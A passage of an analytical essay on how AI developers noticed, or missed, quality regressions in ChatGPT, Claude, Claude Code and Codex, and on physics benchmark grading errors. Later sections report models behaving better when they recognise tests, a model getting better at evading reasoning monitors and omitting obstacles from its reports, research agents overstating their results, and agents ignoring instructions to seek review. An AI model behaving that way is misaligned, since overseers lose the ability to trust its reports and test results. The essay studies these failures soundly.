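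The closest public test of the promise came in August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that month's ChatGPT update, reports a statistically significant regression on a self-harm evaluation. In long conversations with simulated users who try to draw out bad answers, the share of messages that broke OpenAI's rules rose from 3.3% for the previous version to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had seen no increase in undesirable responses in its online experiments, and it launched the update.

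So OpenAI again gave a good live result more weight than a warning, this time a numerical one. It had a better case than in April 2025, because its online experiments measured the harm itself instead of user approval, the offline test was deliberately difficult, and the new model still did better on that test than the version from May. But serious failures are rare in ordinary use, and OpenAI didn't publish the size of its experiments. If the old version fails in one of every 1,000 relevant conversations, an experiment with 10,000 such conversations per version should find about ten failures in it. Thirty failures in the new version would be a clear increase, but 15 could easily be due to chance.

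OpenAI said it would keep monitoring and "investigate the disparities between our offline evaluations and online testing", repeating word for word a promise it had made in May.

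## Complaints that Claude and Codex had got worse, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 version of GPT-4o within days, partly because anyone could post a screenshot of its flattery. Most losses of quality are harder to show. On three later occasions, two involving Anthropic's Claude and one involving OpenAI's coding agent Codex, users complained for weeks that the product had got worse, while the company's own tests showed nothing wrong. Anthropic eventually traced both sets of complaints to real faults. OpenAI found several small problems but no large one, and a user later found a fault that its engineers had missed.

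### Claude in August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to report worse answers from Claude. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company couldn't at first distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the reports had persisted and become more frequent. Its engineers found three faults, all in the systems that run Claude rather than in the models.

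The longest-lasting fault sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic was preparing some servers to let Sonnet 4, one of the Claude models, take in a million tokens (words or word fragments) at a time. From 5 August, about 0.8% of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests went to those servers and got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

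The early reports could have passed for normal variation. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100,000 people use the model and 1% of them complain in an ordinary week. That total of 1,000 rises or falls by 200 for reasons unrelated to the model, such as an outage or a widely shared post. If a fault spoils the work of 0.8% of users and a tenth of those complain, the team gets 80 extra complaints, which is within the usual variation. If the fault affects 16% of users, the team gets 1,600 extra, which is well outside it.

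An offline evaluation would have been no better at detecting the fault. In a test of 1,000 questions, about eight would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if all eight had failed, the score would have fallen by less than one percentage point. A test that bypassed the live routing system would have missed the fault entirely. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

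The fault also affected users unevenly, which the average didn't show. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up messages probably went there too, so some people had a whole conversation with a degraded Claude while most noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. On Amazon's cloud service, which also sells access to Claude, the share of misrouted requests never passed 0.18%. Users therefore gave conflicting reports that could all have been accurate.

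On 25 August Anthropic introduced another fault by misconfiguring its TPUs, Google's AI chips. The wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Claude might put a Thai word in an English answer or make an obvious syntax error in code. Anthropic rolled the setting back on 2 September.

An attempted repair exposed the remaining fault. To write each token, a model calculates a probability for every possible token and picks at random from a list of the most likely. Claude runs across many chips, which must all identify the same tokens as most likely. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that the top token was sometimes missing from the list, and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers fixed what they took to be the cause, a mismatch between calculations at 16-bit and 32-bit precision, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had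 also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens quickly. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, and whether it did could depend on which operations ran before or after it, or whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic confirmed this bug on the small model Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change for that model on 4 September. It rolled back the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports consistent with the bug. Its engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 after a long investigation, but they rolled back the change there too "out of an abundance of caution".

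That decision was reasonable by the rollback threshold given earlier. The same code had already made another model worse, so the probability of harm was not small, and the engineers had found that the exact method of finding the most likely tokens no longer slowed the model much. As a result of the decision, though, Anthropic never learned whether the bug had affected Sonnet 4.

Anthropic had checked its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and small canary releases, but these missed the decline. The company said that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the finished work can miss it. It also said that privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. More fundamentally, it wrote, "we relied too heavily on noisy evaluations". Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but staff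 did not immediately connect the two because the change was routine.

### Three improvements that made Claude Code worse

Complaints rose again in March 2026, mostly about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced them to three changes that the company had intended as improvements.

| Change | Aim | Released | Reversed or fixed | Days |
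|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | Shorter waits, less use of customers' limits | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Clearing old reasoning after an idle hour | Cheaper and faster return to a session | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Limit on answer length | Less verbose answers | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts. At the "high" setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, "medium" was much faster on most tasks but slightly less intelligent, and the company made it the default. Because Anthropic had already measured and accepted this loss, a team that investigates only surprises would have had no reason to look again.

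When users said that Claude Code felt less intelligent, Anthropic first made the setting easier to see and change. Most users left it at medium, which could mean that they were content or that they hadn't noticed the setting. After more complaints, Anthropic restored the higher default and said that lowering it had been "the wrong tradeoff".

The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. It also stores recent conversations in a temporary cache so that the model doesn't have to reprocess everything at each turn. After an idle hour the cache has expired and the conversation must be reprocessed anyway, so the change was meant to save time and money by discarding old reasoning once at that point. Instead, the code discarded it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude had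 less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Each deletion also caused a cache miss, which meant more reprocessing. Anthropic believes this is why some customers reported that their usage limits were draining too fast.

Human reviewers, automated reviews, several layers of tests and the staff's own use all missed the bug, which appeared only in sessions left idle. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them changed how the program displayed reasoning, and this happened to suppress the bug in most sessions. The engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

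Anthropic later ran its automated review tool on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew which change to test, and they don't say how many harmless changes the tool would have flagged.

Anthropic added the length limit to the system prompt because Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy. The prompt limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, and the company released the prompt with the model. During the later investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines of the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic immediately reverted the prompt.

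Weeks of testing can miss a 3% drop if each test is small. Suppose that, in a set of 100 tasks, ten go from pass to fail and seven go from fail to pass, a net loss of three. Chance alone would produce a split at least that bad about 31% of the time. With 1,000 tasks and the same proportions, 100 against 70, it would do so 1.3% of the time. The old tests may also have lacked the kind of task on which a model does worse when it explains itself less, in which case repeating them would not have helped. Anthropic describes the new set as broader, which points to this second explanation.

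Running a broader set of evaluations also produces more false alarms. If a company runs 20 independent evaluations, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one will wrongly flag a harmless change. Anthropic doesn't say how many it ran. The drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Deleting a line from a prompt also takes almost no effort, so reverting was sensible even on fairly weak evidence.

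### What users measured and what Anthropic's staff replied

After reading Anthropic's explanation, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints about Claude Code had been "grounded in real problems". Some users had tried to prove that the problems were real themselves.

The most detailed attempt came from Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD, who posted an analysis on the code-sharing site GitHub in early April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that it covered 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as opening a file or running a program. Claw Times gives some of the results, citing The Register. The average number of times Claude read code before making an edit fell from 6.6 to 2. Laurenzo had also set up a check for Claude stopping too early, dodging responsibility or asking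 for needless permission. It found no cases before 8 March, then an average of ten a day through the end of the month.

Laurenzo counted Claude's actions, which is far better evidence than an impression. She also described her work as consistent throughout, which makes it less likely that the tasks had become harder. Her counts show a change in how Claude worked, but they don't directly measure how good the code was.

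Laurenzo also inferred from the timing that Claude had got worse because Anthropic was gradually hiding its reasoning from users. According to gu-log's *17,871 Thinking Blocks Later* (2026), the hidden share rose from 41.6% to 58.4% around 8 March, the date her other measures worsened.

Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, disagreed in a reply on GitHub, which he also posted to the discussion site Hacker News as bcherny. He said the change hid the reasoning from the screen without reducing it. Transcripts saved on a user's computer would lack the hidden text, so anyone who analysed them might think Claude had reasoned less. Cherny pointed to two other changes. Since 9 February the model had set its own thinking time, and since early March its default effort had been medium. He defended medium as a "sweet spot" between intelligence, speed and cost for most users, and noted that users had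 been notified in a dialog.

Cherny was well placed to know what the display setting did, but hidden reasoning can't explain why Claude opened fewer files, since tool calls stayed visible. The decline Laurenzo measured began four days after Anthropic lowered the default effort and more than two weeks before the company released the caching bug. She seems to have been right that something had changed, and nearly right about when, though her explanation was probably wrong.

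Anthropic restored the higher default within a week after Cherny defended the lower one. Evidently, not everyone had seen the dialog. One person replied to Cherny that they had learned of the change only when the quality "nosedived", and that they had lost perhaps a day's work.

Cherny also changed his diagnosis later. He reported reading five transcripts from a user whose sessions had run at high effort on every request, which meant the default effort level could not be to blame. On the turns where Claude had invented facts, such as a version number, it had done no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected the feature that lets the model decide how long to think, and said the team was investigating. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't list that feature among its three causes. Five transcripts can't show how common the problem was, but some complaints may have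 had a cause the postmortem doesn't list.

Other outside measurements are harder to interpret. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, whose team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security issues and completed tasks. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 3% figure, which is the effect of a single prompt change on one set of test tasks. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. Because this compares two models, it provides very little evidence about whether Claude Code declined during March.

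Nolan also writes that Anthropic first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, then said it had made some of the changes for their benefit, and finally admitted the faults. Some customers said they felt "gaslit". Many suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and was rationing it. The company acknowledged that computing power was a constraint but attributed the faults to specific technical causes, and it has said that it never intentionally degrades its models. Lower effort and less stored reasoning would save computing power whatever the motive, so the changes alone don't show whether Anthropic made them for that reason.

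InfoQ also cites a Reddit user who says the length instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user wrote a workaround and reported better results, which InfoQ takes as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis. But the workaround countered five suspected weaknesses at once, so its success doesn't show that the length limit caused the poor results.

### The search for one cause in Codex

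OpenAI investigated Codex even though it had not measured any drop in performance. User complaints had been increasing since around 15 September 2025, when the company launched the model GPT-5-Codex. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, wrote in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, signed Tibo (2025), that neither the team's own use nor its "top-line product metrics" gave immediate evidence of a problem. The team felt that it did not understand the reports, so it assigned some of its best engineers to them full time.

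OpenAI announced its plan on a Friday in October and published the results a week later. The engineers first improved the feedback command so that they could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that had run it, and they were soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. All OpenAI staff switched to the same setup as outside customers. The engineers also removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of a program on or off for some users, to reduce the number of possible causes.

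A small group then spent Monday to Friday proposing explanations and testing them one at a time. They built statistical models that related hourly user retention to the hardware, software version, time of day and other details of each request. They ran evaluations on every type of hardware and on every version of the program from 0.40 onwards, and reviewed more than 100 code changes in the service that passes requests to the model.

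| Suspect | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Older hardware | Slightly worse in evaluations | OpenAI removed it |
| Summaries of long conversations | Performance fell with each summary in a session | Better summaries and a warning |
| Failed file edits | The model sometimes deleted a file and recreated it | Short-term limits on risky edits |
| A bug in choosing tokens | Answers switched language, in under 0.25% of sessions | A fix |
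| Extra blank lines in requests | No effect on performance | None needed |
| Web search and recent prompt changes | No regression | None needed |

Tibo concluded that no large fault explained a steady decline, and that several small faults and shifts in behaviour had combined. The most instructive of these was that a growing share of sessions had become long enough to need summarising. When a conversation nearly reaches the amount of text the model can read at once, Codex has the model summarise it and continues from the summary. Each summary loses some detail.

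Users can see a real decline even if the software stays the same. Suppose Codex completes 80% of tasks in fresh conversations and 65% in summarised ones. If the summarised share rises from 10% to 30%, the overall success rate falls from 78.5% to 75.5%. An offline evaluation that starts every task in a fresh conversation will still show 80%. OpenAI also noticed that customers were connecting more outside tools to Codex and, based on its evaluations, recommended simpler setups.

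The search missed one large fault, which affected only some users. John Zachary Fitch, a programmer, describes it in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. On 1 October 2025 OpenAI released a version of Codex with a security measure that deleted certain settings before the main program started. Some scientific and graphics-chip software needs those settings to find its fast libraries, and when they were missing it used slow ones without warning. Fitch measured one calculation at 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it, an elevenfold difference, and puts the slowdown for some graphics-chip work at 100 to 300 times.

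The deletion happened before any logging began and produced no error message. OpenAI had tested the faulty version, but presumably not on computers set up in the way that triggered the slowdown. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, with a short test that anyone could repeat, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. OpenAI thanked him in the release notes. His account is somewhat promotional. He writes that OpenAI's debugging team had searched for weeks, whereas Tibo describes a squad that worked for one week.

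Later reports followed both patterns. *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, by Editor J, quotes Sottiaux's posts about a decline in Codex with GPT-5.5. On 15 May 2026 he wrote that the team was investigating. The next day he announced that it had fixed two issues that "could explain" about 48 hours of worse performance, and six hours later he declared the service recovered. OpenAI didn't publish what the issues were, so outsiders can't judge whether they were the whole cause.

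The tracking site Codex Resets collects Sottiaux's announcements about usage limits. In May he confirmed complaints that the limits were draining faster, and said OpenAI had rolled back the optimisation that caused this. In June, after similar complaints, he first wrote that the investigation "hasn't shown users being impacted at large", and later that there had been no single central issue. Such reports continued into the autumn, when OpenAI opened an incident titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026).

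### How long each correction took

Investigations began between about a day and about five weeks after the first complaints, and an early start did not always lead to a quick correction.

| Episode | First reports to investigation | Release of the fault to reversal or fix |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2025 | About three weeks | 8 days for corrupted output, 30 for the first routing fix |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Days | 4, 15 and 34 days |
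| Codex, autumn 2025 | Up to about five weeks | No single fault to reverse |
| Slow libraries in Codex | Unclear | 100 days, but one day after Fitch's report |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex, 2026 | About a day | About two days |

Anthropic says it began investigating the Claude Code problems in early March, within days of the first change. The postmortem appeared roughly seven weeks after that change, as the technology executive Rajesh Jethwa notes in LeadDev, which makes the response look slow. But the caching bug and the length limit did not exist when the investigation began, so for part of those seven weeks new faults were being introduced while engineers looked for earlier ones.

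Anthropic knew what it had changed throughout the 34 days of lower effort, but it took a month to decide that its customers disliked trading intelligence for speed. By contrast, the engineers spent most of the time before the caching fix reproducing and locating the bug. A better test can shorten that kind of delay, but it can't measure how much intelligence customers will give up for faster responses.

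Reports that engineers could reproduce led to the fastest corrections. Anthropic credited its fixes to people who had used the feedback command or posted "specific, reproducible examples". Many complaints that Claude feels lazy may show that something is wrong, and a repeatable test from even one user can identify the fault.

### The case for waiting

Complaints follow almost every release, including good ones, so a company that rolled back whenever a new model drew angry posts would rarely keep one in service. *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026), published by The AI Downside, a site devoted to criticism of AI, collects two days of remarks by paying users after Anthropic and Google released new models in September. One user called a new Claude model "absolutely horrendous", while others defended the releases.

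People also get used to a model. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, the first user admitted having no solid evidence, and another contrasted the current version with the extraordinary one of "those first days". People who were astonished at first may have had an unusually good run, perhaps on easy tasks, which would make ordinary performance feel like a decline. Users' projects and requests also grow. The first user denied that the code had changed much, but nobody had a record of the same task done before and after the perceived decline.

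The same user understandably took comfort from similar posts elsewhere, but a large number of complaints is less informative when people have read each other's posts. Reports from 500 people who each noticed a fault independently would be strong evidence, but if 499 of them started blaming the model for every mistake after reading the first person's post, their complaints add hardly any evidence.

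A complaint also doesn't identify which change to undo. Suppose a company has released 20 changes in a month and thinks there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them has done harm. Each change then has a 2.5% chance of being the cause. By the earlier threshold, rolling back any particular one makes sense only if a missed harm is at least 39 times as bad as a needless rollback. Undoing all 20 would also remove bug fixes and security patches. OpenAI therefore had a good reason to spend a week on diagnosis first.

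It is a poor reason to put off the diagnosis. Companies can easily give clean internal tests too much weight. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance of a real fault, and its tests would catch a fault of this kind only 20% of the time. They also raise a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing is wrong. A clean result then lowers the probability of a fault only to

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 46%.

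The percentages are invented, but a low detection rate is a fair assumption because Anthropic's tests missed the same kinds of subtle decline in both 2025 and 2026. The team in this example has learned almost nothing from its clean result and should be about as worried as before.

Some precautions take little enough effort that a company can start them when the first complaints arrive. It can run a fixed set of tasks through its public service every day. It can also have its staff use the same product as customers, as OpenAI did during the Codex investigation. After the Claude Code faults, Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version.

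### Whether the shortfalls got closer scrutiny

Anthropic's length limit is the clearest sign in these episodes that the companies scrutinized bad results more than good ones. Anthropic shipped the prompt containing the limit after its usual evaluations found no problems, and examined it line by line only after weeks of complaints about Claude Code. OpenAI likewise reread more than 100 code changes because users were unhappy. Neither company describes a similarly large investigation of a result that looked too good, but postmortems are about failures and would be unlikely to mention one.

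OpenAI verified one gain, in version 0.45 of Codex, which used about 10% fewer tokens than before and performed equally well in the evaluations. Its engineers had expected the saving. They checked its effect on quality in October because they were testing every version for losses in performance.

The early weeks of both Claude episodes fit the theory less well. Users were reporting bad news, but for a while Anthropic gave more weight to its own tests, which showed no problem, much as OpenAI had trusted its A/B test over its experts before the GPT-4o launch. Anthropic's engineers acted at once on a bad score, but complaints that no measurement confirmed had to persist and become numerous before the engineers examined them closely.

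Comparing the cost of resumed sessions before and after 26 March might have exposed the caching bug sooner by showing that the intended saving was missing. In the affected sessions, repeated cache misses were probably working against that saving. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone made the comparison.

Users can be suspicious of apparent gains too. The user who started the OpenAI forum thread had noticed that some ChatGPT models, which used to think for ten minutes or more, now replied much faster and often with less material. The user listed this as a symptom of decline, though it would look like progress if judged by response time alone.

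Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. If it does, prompt changes will get the same tests whether or not anybody has complained. For other changes, the company promised longer trials, broader tests and gradual release whenever a change "could trade off against intelligence". These measures depend on somebody recognising that possibility beforehand, and the engineers who wrote the caching change thought it would only make resuming a session cheaper.

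## Evaluation scores that look too good

After the complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic promised to run more evaluations. Evaluations need checking too, because the grader or the answer key can be wrong. Whoever runs them has to decide which results to recheck.

That decision affected the results of a recent physics test. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and the answers are easy to check but hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, got 49 right when it could search the web and run code, at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

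A score like that should, by Twyman's law, make people look for a mistake. Chandra and colleagues looked for mistakes among Astra's apparent failures. They had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the physicists who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. Astra's answer agreed with the corrected solution in every case. Chandra and colleagues describe no similar recheck of the answers they had marked right.

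### Rechecking only the failures

Suppose a model truly solves 50 of 100 problems, and the grader errs 10% of the time in each direction.

| | Marked right | Marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Truly right | 45 | 5 |
| Truly wrong | 5 | 45 |

The recorded score is 50, which is correct only because the grader's errors cancel. If the testers recheck only the failures, they find the five right answers that the grader rejected, and the score rises to 55, which is less accurate even though each correction was justified. If they recheck everything, they also find the five wrong answers that passed, and the score returns to 50.

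More generally, let *p* be the share of problems that the model truly solves and *b* the share of its wrong answers that the grader passes. A perfect recheck of the failures gives a score of

*p* + (1−*p*)*b*.

The excess, (1−*p*)*b*, is never negative, and it shrinks as the model improves because fewer wrong answers are left to slip through.

In *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?* (2023), ChatGPT scored 14 out of 30 (47%) on a mechanics exam. Five of its wrong answers were due only to numerical slips, and five of its right answers rested on flawed reasoning. An instructor who graded all the work by hand would have given it between 46% and 50%, but one who reread only the wrong answers and gave full credit for the five with numerical slips would have given it 63%.

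Astra's score is probably not inflated by nearly that much. Most of the answers are long decimals or lists of numbers, so a wrong answer will rarely match the key by luck. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 also matched the key on 46 of the 49 problems that Astra solved. Even if Astra had truly solved only 48 problems and the grader passed 10% of wrong answers, this would add only 0.2 of a problem to the score on average.

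The more serious risk is that a physicist and a model made the same mistake. This is more likely because some of the physicists used AI tools to help solve their own problems. Chandra and colleagues also added acceptable answers to the key after the final runs, because a few prompts had not specified a convention, and this change could only add passes. Chance seems likely to matter more than either of these issues. Each agent attempted the problems once, and 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 89% to almost 100%.

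### An audit of six physics benchmarks

An audit led by Yale University raises the same question on a larger scale. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked experts to examine six benchmarks because physicists who used AI models in their work had a higher opinion of them than the published scores suggested.

On four of these, the graders had accepted GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to 252 questions and rejected its answers to 250. The reviewers received only the rejected answers, to save them time. They blamed 238 of the rejections (95%) on the question, the answer key or the grader. One grader gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the key had √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity.

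The audit then dropped 143 faulty questions and retested the models on the rest. In the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard academic questions, this left 116 of the 202 text-only questions. GPT-5.6 Sol had already answered 104 of those 116 correctly under the original grading, so it was bound to do well on them. Some of the 104 probably had faulty answer keys too, but the reviewers never saw those questions.

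For the other two benchmarks, specialists examined every question they had the expertise to cover, regardless of how the model had answered, and planned their own approach before reading any reference solution. They found faults in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, and in 21 of 56 in CritPt, which covers research-level physics. They repaired 48 of the 51 faulty questions and dropped the other three.

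| Benchmark | What the experts reviewed | GPT-5.6 Sol before | GPT-5.6 Sol after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 rejected answers out of 202 | 47% | 79% |
| PHYBench | 56 rejected answers out of 100 | 27% | 90% |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 rejected answers out of 100 | 13% | 95% |
| UGPhysics | 22 rejected answers out of 100 | 83% | 92% |
| CMT-Benchmark | All 50 questions | 61% | 87% |
| CritPt | 56 of 70 questions, whatever the answer | 32% | 88% |

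The scores also rose steeply on the last two benchmarks, so the one-sided review can't explain the whole increase. The original scores on these benchmarks were too low. Still, the CritPt figure depends on answers the reviewers worked out themselves, because the official ones were unavailable. Each question had a single reviewer, who could use AI tools, so a mistake shared by the reviewer and the model could go unnoticed here too.

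Ansari and colleagues sensibly started with the failures because they suspected that the benchmarks were too harsh. But checking a random sample of 25 accepted answers would have added only a tenth to the reviewers' work on those four benchmarks and given a rough estimate of *b*.

### Right answers with faulty reasoning

When researchers check the reasoning behind correct answers, they sometimes find mistakes. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 step-by-step solutions to HLE physics questions from three models. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step.

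Those 24 are legitimate passes on a benchmark that counts final answers. They matter more if people take the score as evidence that the model reasons soundly, or plan to use the reasoning itself.

Yeadon and colleagues then asked eight language models to find errors in the solutions, with and without the correct answer. Having the correct answer made the models much better at catching errors in solutions that reached a wrong answer, but there was no sign of improvement on the 24 solutions that reached the right one.

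In a further experiment, the researchers gave seven of the reviewers solutions that contained an error and ended in a wrong answer, and told them that this answer was correct. The share of solutions that the reviewers flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. When the researchers instead supplied a false answer that contradicted a sound solution, the reviewers flagged sound solutions 58 points more often, and they usually claimed to have found an error in the middle of the reasoning.

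This comes much closer to measuring unequal scrutiny directly than most of the evidence on human operators, because the solution stayed the same and only its apparent success changed. An automatic recheck could therefore miss the errors it is meant to find if the model doing it has been shown which answers passed. A team can avoid this by hiding the marks from the model.

AI graders also make mistakes when they are given the correct solution. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gives examples in which five AI models all awarded full marks to answers that human markers had scored zero, and others in which they did the opposite.

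### Perfect scores on familiar problems

OpenAI questioned one of Astra's best results. At the launch, it reported that the model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws in software. The flaws were old, so Astra might have seen them in training, and OpenAI tested it on two newer benchmarks. Its score fell to 39% on the one rebuilt without historical flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch.

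The lower figure gives a better idea of what Astra can do with unfamiliar software, though it doesn't prove that the model had memorised the old flaws, since the new ones may be harder to exploit. OpenAI sought this figure even though it already had a perfect score to advertise.

noze also contrasts OpenAI's figure of 99.9% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with 63% from the people who measure it. A gap that large suggests that the two figures come from different set-ups, in which case neither has to be a mistake. OpenAI's own tables put Astra last on HLE among the models compared. Given how many faults the Yale reviewers found in the physics part of HLE, that result is hard to interpret as well.

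### When a model recognises a test

A good safety score can mislead even if the grader makes no mistakes. A model may detect that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave better than it does in ordinary use.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *m* of real situations. It recognises a share *r* of its tests and always behaves well in those, but otherwise acts as it would in use. The measured rate of misbehaviour is then

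*m*(1−*r*).

If *m* is 4% and the model recognises three-quarters of its tests, the measured rate is 1%. If the next version recognises 90% of them, the rate falls to 0.4%. The developer would see measured misbehaviour drop by more than half, but users would notice no difference.

Real models don't always behave this way. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave the same anyway, or may take more liberties because nothing real seems to be at stake. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions gives only a rough estimate of *r*. Developers can make their tests more realistic or compare the results with samples of ordinary use, but neither gives an exact correction.

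In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's tests and risks, Anthropic wrote that the model had recognised many of its alignment tests and generally behaved unusually well when it did. These tests check whether a model acts as its developers intend. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, it misbehaved more in some cases. They concluded that evaluation awareness explained part of the improvement in its scores, but that the model had also become substantially safer.

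In one test that OpenAI published at launch, Astra exceeded the scope of its task in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A score of zero leaves some doubt even if the model doesn't realize it is being tested. A model that passes all of 100 independent tests could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on 3 September, the day the rollout began. Six days later OpenAI revised the section on alignment to identify the tests it had built after training, which are more informative because the model can't have practised on them. OpenAI also added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and told readers to weigh Astra's results alongside its remaining failures, the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. It also revised its discussion of cases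 in which the model reasons about how it will be graded.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests. Its system card reports more signs that the model recognized when it was being evaluated, and in some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI disclosed that in two tests the model more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work.

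An unchanged score is less reassuring if the new model recognises more of its tests. If two versions both misbehave in 1% of tests, but the older one recognises 75% of its tests and the newer one 80%, then by the formula above the rate of misbehaviour in use has risen from 4% to 5%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real values of *r*.

A model can get a reassuringly low score on tests of dangerous abilities by refusing to answer. OpenAI routinely corrects for this, whether or not anyone is suspicious of the score, by counting refusals as successes. If a model answers 40 of 100 dangerous questions correctly and refuses another 30, OpenAI treats 70 as the upper limit of its ability.

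### Models that report on their own research

Developers increasingly use models to run experiments and write up the results, and these reports can also be too favourable. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method that would match one people had recently developed, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

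Epoch had a human result to compare the results with. A company that asks an agent to solve a new problem usually doesn't, so someone has to rerun the experiments or at least inspect the raw output. Two newer models did better on the test, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence that they could have invented it.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the AI as Normal Technology study of two research agents described earlier, used a similar safeguard. Each agent worked on the same question as an existing study whose results were still unpublished, a method the paper calls "shadow evaluation". The agents ignored explicit instructions about how long to spend on exploration and how often to get reviews from AI tools, so instructing an agent to have its work reviewed doesn't guarantee that it will.

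Epoch AI has also compared high benchmark scores with performance on ordinary work. According to *Our latest work*, Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own organisation in November 2026. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of model capabilities.

### Effects on release decisions

Three of the organizations followed up on good results. OpenAI looked for a harder test after a perfect score, Anthropic investigated why its model was behaving so well, and Epoch tested whether the leading models could do its own work. The two physics studies better fit the idea that good news goes unchecked, because the researchers concentrated on the models' failures and spent less effort on their successes.

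Releases that changed because a score looked too good are much harder to find. The physicists and Epoch were outside the companies whose models they tested, and their checks changed only the published estimates of what the models could do.

High scores on dangerous abilities affected the release of Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response. Before the release, it announced that only a group of testers could at first use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. Under some companies' rules, crossing a capability threshold can even stop training.

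OpenAI imposed those limits because it believed Astra's hacking ability was real and considered it dangerous, though a result that is bad for safety can be good for a product. With ExploitBench, by contrast, OpenAI doubted the score because it looked implausibly good. The 39% result suggested that Astra was less capable, but OpenAI still classed the model as Critical.

For the alignment scores, the visible effect was a change in wording. OpenAI may have discussed the limits of its tests before the launch, since the findings on evaluation awareness came from its own work. But it expanded its warning about those limits six days after the rollout began, when some organisations were already using the model.

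## OpenAI's pauses in training and testing in 2026

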